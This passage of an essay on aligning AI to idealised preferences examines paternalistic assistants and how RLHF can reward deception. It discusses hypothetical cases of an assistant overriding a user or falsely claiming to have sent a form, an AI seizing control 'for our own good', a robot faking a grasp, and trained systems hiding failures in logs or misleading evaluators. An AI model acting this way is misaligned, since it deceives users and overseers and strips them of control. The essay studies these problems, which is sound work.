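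The distinction would be trivial for some machines. Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a particular place in its code. They could give Clippy as much knowledge as they liked and check that the line hadn't changed, but they could also just read the line, so idealisation would add nothing. People have no such line, and their beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together. The procedure has to produce a definite set of values from all of these. Anna's belief about her employer's contributions is like Alfred's belief about Doggo, but how she weighs restaurant meals now against comfort at 80 is a question about her ends.

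### Can one adviser know every life?

An adviser who compares the nurse's life with the sculptor's has to know what both would be like for Anna. Descriptions may not be enough, since part of what makes a life good or bad is how it feels to live it. In papers published between 1988 and 1995, Rosati, Loeb, Velleman and Sobel all gave reasons to doubt that anyone could know this about all of a person's possible lives.

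Sobel gives the example of an adviser who has to compare all the first kisses a person might have had. After experiencing a few of them, she has been kissed before, so she cannot learn what the next would have been like as a first. The same problem arises for lives whose character depends on innocence or ignorance. Someone who has lived as a cosmopolitan traveller cannot then find out what it is like to spend a contented life in one village, knowing little about the alternatives.

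One possible repair is to have the adviser forget each life before she begins the next, so that earlier lives don't affect how she experiences later ones, and then recover all the memories at the end. But she would still have to compare the lives with some particular temperament. If she is ambitious when she compares them, the village may look small to her, though it did not when she lived there, and if she is tired, it may look like paradise. Rosati argues at length that no single temperament gives a person fair access to all the lives she might lead, because understanding some of them from the inside requires caring about different things.

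Carlsmith argues that an adviser able to handle full information would have to be so much cleverer than any human that it is no longer obvious why its opinion should matter. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the appeal to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and that it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could choose a world of happy puppies instead, and he cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has become something alien.

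These objections are strongest against a definition that covers every possible life, and much weaker when the options are similar. Anna can get a fair idea of what living on £60 less a month is like by trying it, and she can talk to people who retired on small pensions. Sobel points out that some defenders of idealisation never required omniscience. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. But even these modest versions have less authority when Anna has to choose between lives that would make her into different people, and those are the choices on which she most needs advice.

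### Why prefer informed attitudes at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles a subjectivist to idealise. He compares idealising desires to maintaining a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism before relying on a watch because the correct time does not depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and this reason for maintaining it would disappear. Idealising a person's desires likewise makes sense if there are independent facts about what is good for her and idealised desires track them more reliably. But subjectivists deny that there are such facts. They hold that her desires make things good for her, so they need another reason to use idealised desires instead of the ones she has.

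A subjectivist could reply that idealised desires give better answers. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but objects that many theories could give the same answers and that adjusting a theory until it gets the right results is ad hoc. People do try to imagine their options more fully before deciding, but Enoch thinks this doesn't support the subjectivist, because they do so out of an implicit belief in independent facts about value. He does allow that a subjectivist could justify idealising by openly revising the everyday concept of value. Sobel notes that several leading subjectivists presented their views as revisions of this kind.

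Sobel also offers a reason to idealise that Enoch had not considered. Someone who wants an option under a false impression of it wants, in a sense, the option as she imagines it rather than as it is. Information makes her desire respond to the actual option. Similarly, the organisers of a careful ice-cream tasting might have people cleanse their palates between flavours, arrive equally hungry and taste in varying orders, so that they taste what is really in the cup. The organisers need no theory of which flavour anyone ought to prefer. So idealisation can track an independent fact about what the options are like, rather than about what is good.

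This seems a good answer in Alfred's case. It also explains why a change in desire caused by information should count for more than one caused by, say, a blow to the head. But it does little to rule out Harriet's desire that her co-worker suffer, which may be perfectly responsive to what his suffering would be like. Nor does it explain why an idealised Francene should be consistent. Sobel's reply therefore justifies only the part of idealisation that supplies information, and anyone who wants to remove vicious, weak-willed or incoherent desires needs a further argument. Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, disputes even this limited reply. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that both critics and defenders overlook how much the roles of idealisation can differ within a subjectivist theory.

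### Three ways to choose a procedure

If information alone does not settle what a person's ends should be, someone has to choose the rest of the procedure. Carlsmith considers choosing it without reference to the person's attitudes, based on the attitudes she has, or based on the attitudes she would have if idealised, and he finds a problem with each.

Full information is the most natural candidate for a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever their attitudes. A person who has it knows every fact about the world, so she need not fear that a later discovery will overturn her decision. But if knowing a few facts does not settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see why knowing all of them would. She would still have to weigh conflicting wants. Seeking reflective equilibrium would not settle the matter, since there are many ways to do it, which give different weights to simplicity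 and common sense. In physics one can prefer the way of reasoning that predicts better, but on the subjectivist's view there is no independent result to predict for ultimate ends. Carlsmith adds that full information can be applied to almost anything. One can ask what an ant would value if it knew everything, but few people would base their treatment of the ant on the answer.

Path dependence makes this worse. Carlsmith suggests that reading a certain novel or having a certain experience early in her reflection, rather than late, may leave someone with quite different values, even if she eventually takes in everything. Suppose that Anna's concern for her future security stands at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Caring for an aunt who has run out of money would move it halfway to 1, and a blissful year of travel would move it halfway to 0. If she cares for her aunt and then travels, she goes from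 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If she travels first, she goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. She has the same experiences and knows the same facts in either case, but she would choose a different pension depending on the order.

Beliefs need not depend on order in this way. Someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule multiplies her initial odds by the strength of each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. No comparable rule governs what a person should come to want after a year of travel. One could average the results over all the orders, but one would have to justify that procedure too.

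Perhaps each person should decide which procedure identifies her ideal preferences. If Anna trusts calm reflection more than her moods, then calm reflection is the right procedure for her. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, say that something like this already happens whenever a theorist requires full information, no pressure and plenty of time. These requirements are themselves meta-preferences (preferences about preferences), and not everyone has to share them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

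Carlsmith objects that people's attitudes to procedures are as conflicted as their other attitudes. Anna may trust calm reflection on Monday and her gut on Friday. She cannot settle this by using the best procedure, because she is undecided about which procedure is best. Even if her meta-preferences were clear, it is hard to say why they should always prevail, since Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire, for example, is itself just another desire. Franklin and colleagues agree that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. And if Anna's current attitudes determine the procedure, she cannot be mistaken about it. Someone who favoured a procedure that locked in her present beliefs and excluded all further evidence would, on this view, have idealised herself correctly.

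One could reply that she would not favour such a procedure if she were more idealised, but that requires a procedure for idealising her attitudes to procedures, and so on without end. One could stop at a procedure that anyone who had been through it would endorse, but this condition is too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed Anna into caring only about paperclips, she might well believe afterwards that the brainwashing had shown her what matters. One could also stop at some very thorough procedure, such as ten copies of Anna thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step. Carlsmith objects that one can always ask why it should not be a hundred copies.

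Both objections apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. He wanted the system to extrapolate people's wishes the way they would wish it to. If this refers to their present wishes, they may have no settled view on how to extrapolate them, and if it refers to their extrapolated wishes, the definition is circular.

### Convergence, and how much is enough

None of this would matter much if all reasonable procedures gave the same result. Smith hopes for this kind of convergence. He thinks that people who talk about reasons for action presuppose that all fully rational people would agree on what to do in given circumstances, and he accepts that there are no such reasons if they would not agree. Carlsmith treats convergence as a possibility that would be convenient. Whether it would happen is partly an empirical question about human psychology, and nobody can yet run the procedures that would test it. People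 who have thought about ethics for a lifetime still disagree, though they have had much less time and information than the theories assume.

Carlsmith also considers a weaker reply, that some indeterminacy is tolerable. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are clearly bald. Carlsmith's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but almost none of them wants to spend his life eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake by nearly all their standards if he did. The same can hold for procedures. People who cannot agree on the best way to vote can still agree to reject one that makes everybody lose.

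Idealised preferences can have a modest use even if they are partly indeterminate. Nearly every informed Anna would want her employer's full contribution, so an assistant can treat 3 per cent as a probable mistake whichever procedure it favours. The same Annas might divide between 6 and 15 per cent, in which case their agreement would rule out some answers but not select one. RLHF requires a single score for every answer, so a developer using it would have to get the rest of the ranking from another source.

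Carlsmith ends up giving idealised selves a smaller role. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. On his view, what a person would want under certain conditions is one more fact for her to consider, and she still has to choose how to respond. He likes to consult an imaginary "ghost" of himself that can travel anywhere and watch how different choices would turn out, but he treats it as an adviser he may overrule. If he is right, some of Anna's values do not exist until she makes a choice, and no extrapolation could find them beforehand.

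### Could AI systems do the reflection?

Even if no definition is complete, a sufficiently capable AI system might continue people's reflection in a way they would accept. Carlsmith discusses this in a 2026 essay, the ninth in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. AI systems will have to do a lot of this, because they will face situations that neither their training nor human experience covers.

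His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral practices to this case. People could still care which way an AI system chose, because one way is in some sense theirs, even if they cannot describe it. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like" philosophy, and he leaves open whether it is also correct in any deeper sense. He acknowledges that people may reflect in different ways, which raises the question of whose philosophy the system should follow, just as there is a question of whose values it should have.

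Carlsmith separates being able to do such philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, since a superintelligent system would know how humans would extend their concepts. The main difficulty is getting the system to reason that way when it could reason in another. This may be especially hard to train in ethics, because no later observation shows whether a moral conclusion was right, whereas a forecaster eventually learns whether her forecast came true. Human raters could reward conclusions they find agreeable, which would bring back the problem that idealisation was meant to solve.

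The difficulties of 2021 still apply to the essay, because a method that is "ours" is fixed by people's attitudes, actual or idealised. But Carlsmith now needs the method only to produce acceptable behaviour in the cases that actually come up, not to be exactly right, because he does not want to build an AI system that reflects without limit and then remakes the world according to its conclusions. A system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter, and one that was unsure could often ask. Many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as killing everyone, can be recognised as bad without subtle philosophy. He would first build systems that reliably avoid such acts and follow instructions, and then use them to help with the harder questions.

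He makes an exception for the question of what counts as manipulation, which he thinks people may not be able to put off. An AI system good enough to help people reflect could probably also manipulate them while doing so, so from the start it would need a sound idea of how helping differs from manipulating.

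## The case against aligning AI to idealised preferences

Suppose Anna's employer will raise staff pension contributions to 6 per cent on Friday, except for those who send in an opt-out form. Anna asks her AI assistant to send the form. The assistant has good evidence that Anna would choose 6 per cent if she went through the figures, so if it is aligned to her idealised preferences, it has a reason to ignore her request.

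Many people would feel that the AI should send the form anyway. One explanation is that a hypothetical Anna has no authority over the real one. Other critics object to aligning AI with preferences at all, idealised or not. Another difficulty is that an AI system usually serves many people, who might still disagree however well informed they were.

### Overruling a competent adult

Anna has to live on her salary, and nobody doubts that she is competent to decide how to spend it. She can give someone power of attorney to manage her money, but she chooses that person and can dismiss them. She did not choose her idealised self and will probably never become her. Nobody can consult that idealised self either, so in practice the assistant would overrule Anna based on its own prediction of what her idealised self would say.

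How serious this is depends on what the assistant does with the prediction. It could tell Anna that her employer will match the extra contributions, recommend 6 per cent, and send the form if she still wants it to. This wouldn't override her decision, though some people dislike even this kind of advice. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

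The assistant could also refuse to send the form. If Anna can send it herself in five minutes, she loses very little. But if the assistant is her only way of reaching the payroll department before Friday, refusing has the same effect as raising her contribution. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses an assistant that won't let its user buy meat because that would violate its normative constraints. The paper argues that such an assistant could in principle coerce people, but that whether it does depends partly on background conditions. These presumably include whether the user can still buy meat without the assistant.

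Finally, the assistant could act against her wishes, for example by telling her it had sent the form when it had not. The authority objection seems right here. Anna would find £60 missing from her pay each month because of a decision she had refused to make, and an accurate prediction would not make it her decision.

An assistant has many options between obeying a user and overriding her. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how language models respond to emotionally vulnerable users, criticises existing approaches for leaving most of these options unspecified. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) takes one of them, soft paternalism, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. If a user wants to share her brain data with a company that the assistant distrusts, the assistant goes ahead once she has shown that she understands what she is doing. Anna's assistant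 could ask her what would happen to her employer's contributions if she changed jobs. If she wrongly says she would lose them, it explains the rule. If she knows the rule and still wants to stay at 3 per cent, it sends the form. She must be able to answer the questions correctly while disagreeing with the assistant, because if it took her refusal as proof that she had not understood, only people who followed its advice would pass.

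This procedure removes a false belief, as idealisation does, but then follows the choice the actual Anna makes rather than predicting where long reflection would lead her. Debate also ends with an actual person's verdict, so scalable oversight is less open to the authority objection than extrapolation is, at least when the judge is the person affected. When the judge is a stranger, Anna could object that an informed stranger has no more authority over her than her ideal self does.

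An idealiser can reply that a fully informed Anna would probably not want anyone to override the actual Anna. Ideal-adviser theories already take account of her circumstances, including how much she would resent being overridden. And as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, some accounts of well-being make unmanipulated preference part of a person's welfare, so bypassing her will harms her even if she ends up richer. These replies protect most people most of the time. But they make Anna's right to refuse depend on a prediction about her, and the idealised selves of some procrastinators might well be grateful for a push. *The Veto Variable* adds that only some of the people whose welfare an AI system affects can veto its actions. A system that aimed at humanity's welfare could therefore have reason to seize control from its overseers "for our own good", even if it counted their loss of autonomy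 as a harm.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a flourishing life when an AI system resists a person's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term good. It mentions individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. If AI were aligned to idealised preferences, whoever chose the idealisation procedure would have much of the power to define a flourishing life.

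### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Even if Anna's idealised self had authority, her preferences might be the wrong thing to ask about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects what it calls the preferentist approach, which consists of four theses. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and that developers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard. The third is that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The fourth is that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. A developer could idealise everyone's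 preferences and still accept all four theses.

One complaint is that preferences are thin, because they only rank one option above another. People act for reasons, which they express in thick concepts such as honesty, beauty or health that both describe and evaluate. Suppose two of Anna's colleagues also choose 3 per cent, one because she supports her mother and the other because he likes restaurants. Their rankings are identical, but if the mother then wins the lottery, only the first colleague has a reason to save more. An assistant could not have learned this from the rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system has to learn how people construct their preferences if it is to extend them to new situations in ways those people would endorse.

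They also argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equal. If they were equal, a slightly better salary at home would make her prefer to stay, and it probably doesn't. Neither a utility function nor a reward model's single score can represent her position, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Two scores for each option can represent it. The democracy might score 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and the other country 2 and 9. If she prefers an option only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on one, she prefers neither, even if the democracy's security score rises to 3.

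Some theorists think that rational people must close such gaps, since otherwise a trader could exploit them. She prefers the democracy with the better salary (A+) to the democracy with the original salary (A), but cannot rank the other country (B) against either. A trader might get her to swap A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves her worse off than when she started. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, the philosophers Thornley and Petersen have shown that she can avoid this by refusing any option she likes less than one she gave up earlier. She then turns down the second swap and keeps her gaps without losing anything. So an idealisation procedure that produced a complete ranking would give her preferences that rationality does not require.

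Gaps in preferences may be common. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that in two decision-making experiments by Cettolin and Riedl, about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. An idealiser can accept all this, because an informed Anna need not rank every option, and an adviser could report her reasons as well as her choices. The points about thickness and gaps are objections to compressing idealised preferences into a single score rather than to idealising them.

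Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution, which works when people's preferences change because they have learned something or thought harder. It does not work when someone's values have drifted or she has chosen a new way of life, because her later preferences are not better informed than her earlier ones.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system be aligned with the norms that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. They argue that RLHF already works like this, however developers describe it. Raters who mark one answer as more helpful or less harmful are usually judging how well it meets a standard, not saying what they want for themselves. If this is right, it is misleading to describe scalable oversight as idealised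 RLHF. Better-informed raters would apply the standard of helpfulness more accurately, which is valuable, but this would bring the model closer to that standard rather than to anyone's idealised preferences.

On their account, a good assistant does not assume that it knows for certain what a person wants, or that her preferences in one context carry over to another. When her options are incomparable, it helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help her harm them. Such an assistant would probably explain the pension rule to Anna and then send the form. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. If Anna values independence in old age, an assistant could cite that as a reason not to send the form, and she would face the authority problem again.

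*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which represent values together with their structure and justification. It criticises attempts to "launder" preferences by removing biases. A person's preference ranking does not determine what counts as full information, or which of her choices result from addiction, so anyone laundering her preferences has to settle these questions on other grounds. Laundering also removes biases without identifying what she cares about. Written principles have a different weakness. The instruction to be helpful does not determine whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the concepts, or refuse.

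A model could add structure in several ways. It could count as values only things that are part of living well, which excludes mere means such as wealth. It could accept a norm only if a community practises it, or a value only if it remains useful from many people's points of view. It could also require a new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an oversight.

Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first said that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they cared about, for example, whether she could talk to a trusted mentor with more experience of life. Participants then judged whether someone in that situation would become wiser by following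 one value rather than another. The method combined these judgements to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This is encouraging, since Americans are bitterly divided on the question. However, people's agreement that a result is fair does not show that it is wise, and the model that conducts the interviews might influence their answers. Asking which value would make someone wiser is also close to asking what she would want after reflection. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and they too want assistants to separate fleeting wants from values that users would endorse on reflection.

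### People who would still disagree

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel considers six possible goals for alignment and arrives at shared norms. A system that follows instructions literally may give its user exactly what she asked for rather than what she meant, as happened to King Midas. A system that follows her intentions avoids this, but her intentions may be misinformed or harmful. Revealed preferences can guide a system when nobody is there to direct it, but many choices reflect mistakes or lowered expectations, and some people want to control or hurt others.

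Gabriel has two objections to informed preferences. First, a developer can't read them directly from people's behaviour, because someone has to apply a corrective filter. Second, as David Hume argued, a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still want to harm herself or others. A more demanding idea of rationality could rule out some ends as irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to ends at all, and those who think it does disagree about which ends it requires.

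The next candidate for alignment is a person's objective interests, such as health, security, education and relationships. People disagree less about these, but stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel therefore ends with values. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society, so he also has to say whose definition counts.

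He does not think that discovering the true moral theory would solve this. Following John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people would still disagree, because evidence and argument would not convince them all. Building powerful AI on one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone else, which could become a form of domination. Idealised preferences raise the same problem if idealised people still disagree. Suppose Anna's pension scheme has 10,000 members and must decide whether its default fund will hold shares in arms manufacturers. Some members would refuse to profit from weapons however much they knew, while others, equally well informed, would think that a country's defence deserves investment. Adding up their idealised preferences would produce a decision, but the losing side might see no reason to accept it except that they were outnumbered.

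Gabriel looks instead for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing. Some may already have wide support from people with different reasons, as human rights do. Others might be the principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own moral beliefs or position in society. People could also settle principles by discussion and voting. Members who will never agree about arms might agree that anyone may move to another fund. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people don't need a shared norm when one person's use of AI barely affects anyone else, so Anna can choose her own contribution rate. Li warns that participation has drawbacks too, because groups that lack the institutions to organise it may get worse-aligned AI.

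### Does a fair agreement need idealising too?

Suppose the pension scheme asks its members to approve a rule that its own AI assistant should recommend 3 per cent to everyone. Nine in ten approve after reading a leaflet that leaves out the employer's matching contributions. Few people would think this vote justified the rule. An idealiser can therefore reply that agreements bind people only if they knew what they were agreeing to and nobody manipulated them. The critics now need to impose on agreements the same kind of conditions they rejected for preferences.

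Several of the critics' own concerns support this reply. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, we cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Relying only on expressed consent raises the same problem. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws, objects to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people with bad values may simply endorse those values when they negotiate. Gabriel wants principles that people endorse on reflection, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. His veil of ignorance is also a kind of idealisation, although it removes information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use hypothetical agreements where actual ones are missing, and they favour models of human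 decisions that indicate what people would do if they were more thoughtful and informed.

The critics therefore need some filter, but this does not mean they need an ideal end state. A court can set aside a contract because the seller lied, without working out what the buyer would have signed if she had known everything. The pension scheme could hold its vote again with an accurate leaflet, a speaker from each side, a month for discussion and a right to reopen the question in two years. The organisers can take these steps, and outsiders can check that they did. The result would then stand, even if ideally informed members would have voted differently.

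This avoids much of what makes the ideal hard to define. Nobody has to know what every possible life is like, or how many copies of Anna should reflect and for how many years. Path dependence is also less of a problem. The members might have voted the other way if they had heard the speakers in reverse order, but their vote still produced one decision, whereas a prediction that gives two answers doesn't determine which to follow. They only need to be sure that nobody chose the order to get a particular result.

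Hypothetical agreements do not have this advantage. Without a vote, someone has to predict how informed members would have voted, and decide how much those members would know and how they would have learned it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect hypothetical agreement to be generally necessary, because actual agreements leave gaps and negotiating takes a lot of resources. An assistant that answers millions of requests could not put each one to a vote. People could review a sample of its decisions and overturn the ones they rejected, but between reviews the assistant would rely on a guess about what they would accept.

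Fair conditions do not guarantee a decent result either. The members might agree, with full information and no pressure, on a rule that shifts costs to future employees. An idealiser could say that better people would not have agreed to this. The critics could protect certain rights from any vote, as Gabriel's interest in human rights suggests. Both responses depend on a moral judgement that does not come from the vote.

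Someone also has to decide which beliefs the leaflet should correct. A member who opposes investing in shares because "the stock market is gambling" may be wrong about long-term returns, or she may know the figures and object to living off speculation. In the second case, there is no false belief for the leaflet to correct.

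## Can false beliefs be separated from what a person wants?

OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators wanted the robot to grasp the object, but they approved of this behaviour because they misjudged where the hand was. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

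The lines corrected a false belief without changing what the evaluators wanted, which is what idealisation is meant to do for preferences that rest on a mistake. Debate would be used to get the same result by giving an opponent a reason to point out the gap between the hand and the object. Lang and Forré suggest instead that the evaluator keep her false belief and the developer reinterpret her verdict. If he knows that she thought the hand had grasped a ball, he can treat her approval as approval of grasping. He needs a belief model to do this, which describes what an evaluator thinks happened, given what she saw. A belief model could help when nobody can show her everything an AI system did. But the developer has to work out which part of her verdict comes from what she believes and which from what she wants.

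### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a developer ignores the evaluator's beliefs. In their model, she sees only an observation o, such as a log file. She forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events s is, and scores the observation by the average value of those events, weighted by her belief:

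$$\text{score}(o)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Here G(s) is the true value of the events to her. When she compares two observations, the Bradley–Terry formula uses her scores instead of the true values. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns her scores, and training then favours the system whose results look best to her. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant that installs software can suppress its own error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log.

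A hypothetical case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose an AI system processes data overnight and leaves a log for an evaluator to read. She values a success at 1, a failure that shows up in the log at −1, and a hidden failure at −2 because she will go on to use the bad results. The work succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A clean log makes her 90 per cent sure of success, so she scores it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

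| System | What it is really worth | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its failures | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.02 |
| Hides its failures | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 | 0.7 |

Training on her scores would strongly favour the system that hides its failures, even though she would be better off with the other system. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend it and the system has no concept of deception.

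Her 90 per cent is a reasonable guess for someone who doesn't know which system she is dealing with. If the system reports its failures, every clean log comes from a success, and if it hides them, only 60 per cent do. If she knew which system she had, she would score a clean log at 1 for the first and −0.2 for the second, and the two systems' average scores would match their true values of 0.2 and −0.2. More generally, Lang and colleagues point out that an evaluator who knew exactly how a system behaves, and who reasoned perfectly, would give accurate feedback on average even if she observed nothing. But they regard this as unrealistic, and it is especially so during training, when the system's behaviour keeps changing.

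Suspicion helps only up to a point. In this example, hiding failures scores better than reporting them whenever she thinks a clean log has more than a one in three chance of meaning success. If she becomes wary enough to put the chance at 30 per cent, a clean log scores −1.1 and hiding failures no longer raises the system's score. However, the system can then raise its score by attaching a long proof to every success. If reading the proof reduces the value of a success from 1 to 0.8, the system is worth 0.08 on average instead of 0.2. Its score is also 0.08, compared with −1.06 for honest logs without proofs, so training would favour the proofs.

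Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and the other failure deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observation, they prove that if training on scores selects a system that is not truly best, and the truly best system does not get the best score, then the selected system must show at least one of these failures compared with the truly best one.

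### Do trained models mislead people?

The evaluator in the log example goes wrong because she lacks information, but people can also have all the information and lack the time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two small language models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, after reading the model's argument for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

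For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

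RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators also became worse at judging:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
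| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent on a choice between two answers is worse than tossing a coin. The evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they hadn't become lazier. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

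In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this apparently strong evidence for deceptive inflation. After reviewing the code, they argue that much of the result may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and the reward very easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, ran it again, and found no support for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

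If they are right, the experiment is better evidence about human evaluators than about ordinary RLHF. The evaluators still accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, whatever went wrong in training. So a model that has learned to exploit a poor reward can also mislead people who are trying to judge it carefully. How often normal training produces such a model is still unknown.

### Recovering the values behind a mistaken score

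Suppose the developer in the log example knows that a clean log makes the evaluator 90 per cent sure of success. He wants to work out from her score of 0.7 what she thinks a success (S) and a hidden failure (H) are worth. He has one equation with two unknowns:

$$0.9\,S+0.1\,H=0.7$$

The true values, 1 and −2, satisfy it. But so do 0.7 and 0.7, which would mean she doesn't mind hidden failures. Values of 0 for a success and 7 for a hidden failure also fit. If the developer picked either wrong pair, he would again train a system to hide its failures, even though he had described her beliefs perfectly.

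Now suppose that another log contains an ambiguous warning, which leaves her 50 per cent sure of success and 50 per cent sure of a hidden failure. She scores it −0.5, which adds a second equation:

$$0.5\,S+0.5\,H=-0.5$$

Only S = 1 and H = −2 satisfy both. The developer can now see that a hidden failure is worse for her than a visible one, so he should train the system to report its failures. He can work this out even if she was quite wrong about what happened on both nights, as long as he knows what she believed.

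According to Lang and colleagues, a wrong set of values generally fits all the feedback if its differences from the true values average out to zero under every belief the evaluator forms. Lowering the value of success by 0.3 and raising that of hidden failure by 2.7 leaves the score unchanged for an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure of success, but raises it by 1.2 for one who is 50 per cent sure. The ambiguity disappears when every possible difference would change at least one score. If the evaluator only compares observations, the developer can recover her values only up to a constant, which is as harmless here as in ordinary RLHF.

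Lang and colleagues tried this on four toy problems with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, while a version that took account of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Her feedback left her values ambiguous in the fourth problem. It also left them ambiguous in one of the three that succeeded, and they put that success down to luck.

A developer will never know someone's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values. How small the first mistake must be depends on how much her beliefs vary between observations. If the developer thinks the ambiguous log left her 57 per cent sure instead of 50, he infers that a success is worth 1.06 and a hidden failure −2.57, which is close enough. But if that log had left her 85 per cent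 sure, almost as sure as the first log did, she would have scored it 0.55. Overestimating her confidence by the same seven points would then lead him to infer −0.05 for a success and 7.45 for a hidden failure. He therefore needs observations that leave her with quite different beliefs, and those may be rare if the system has learned to make everything look fine.

### Where a belief model could come from

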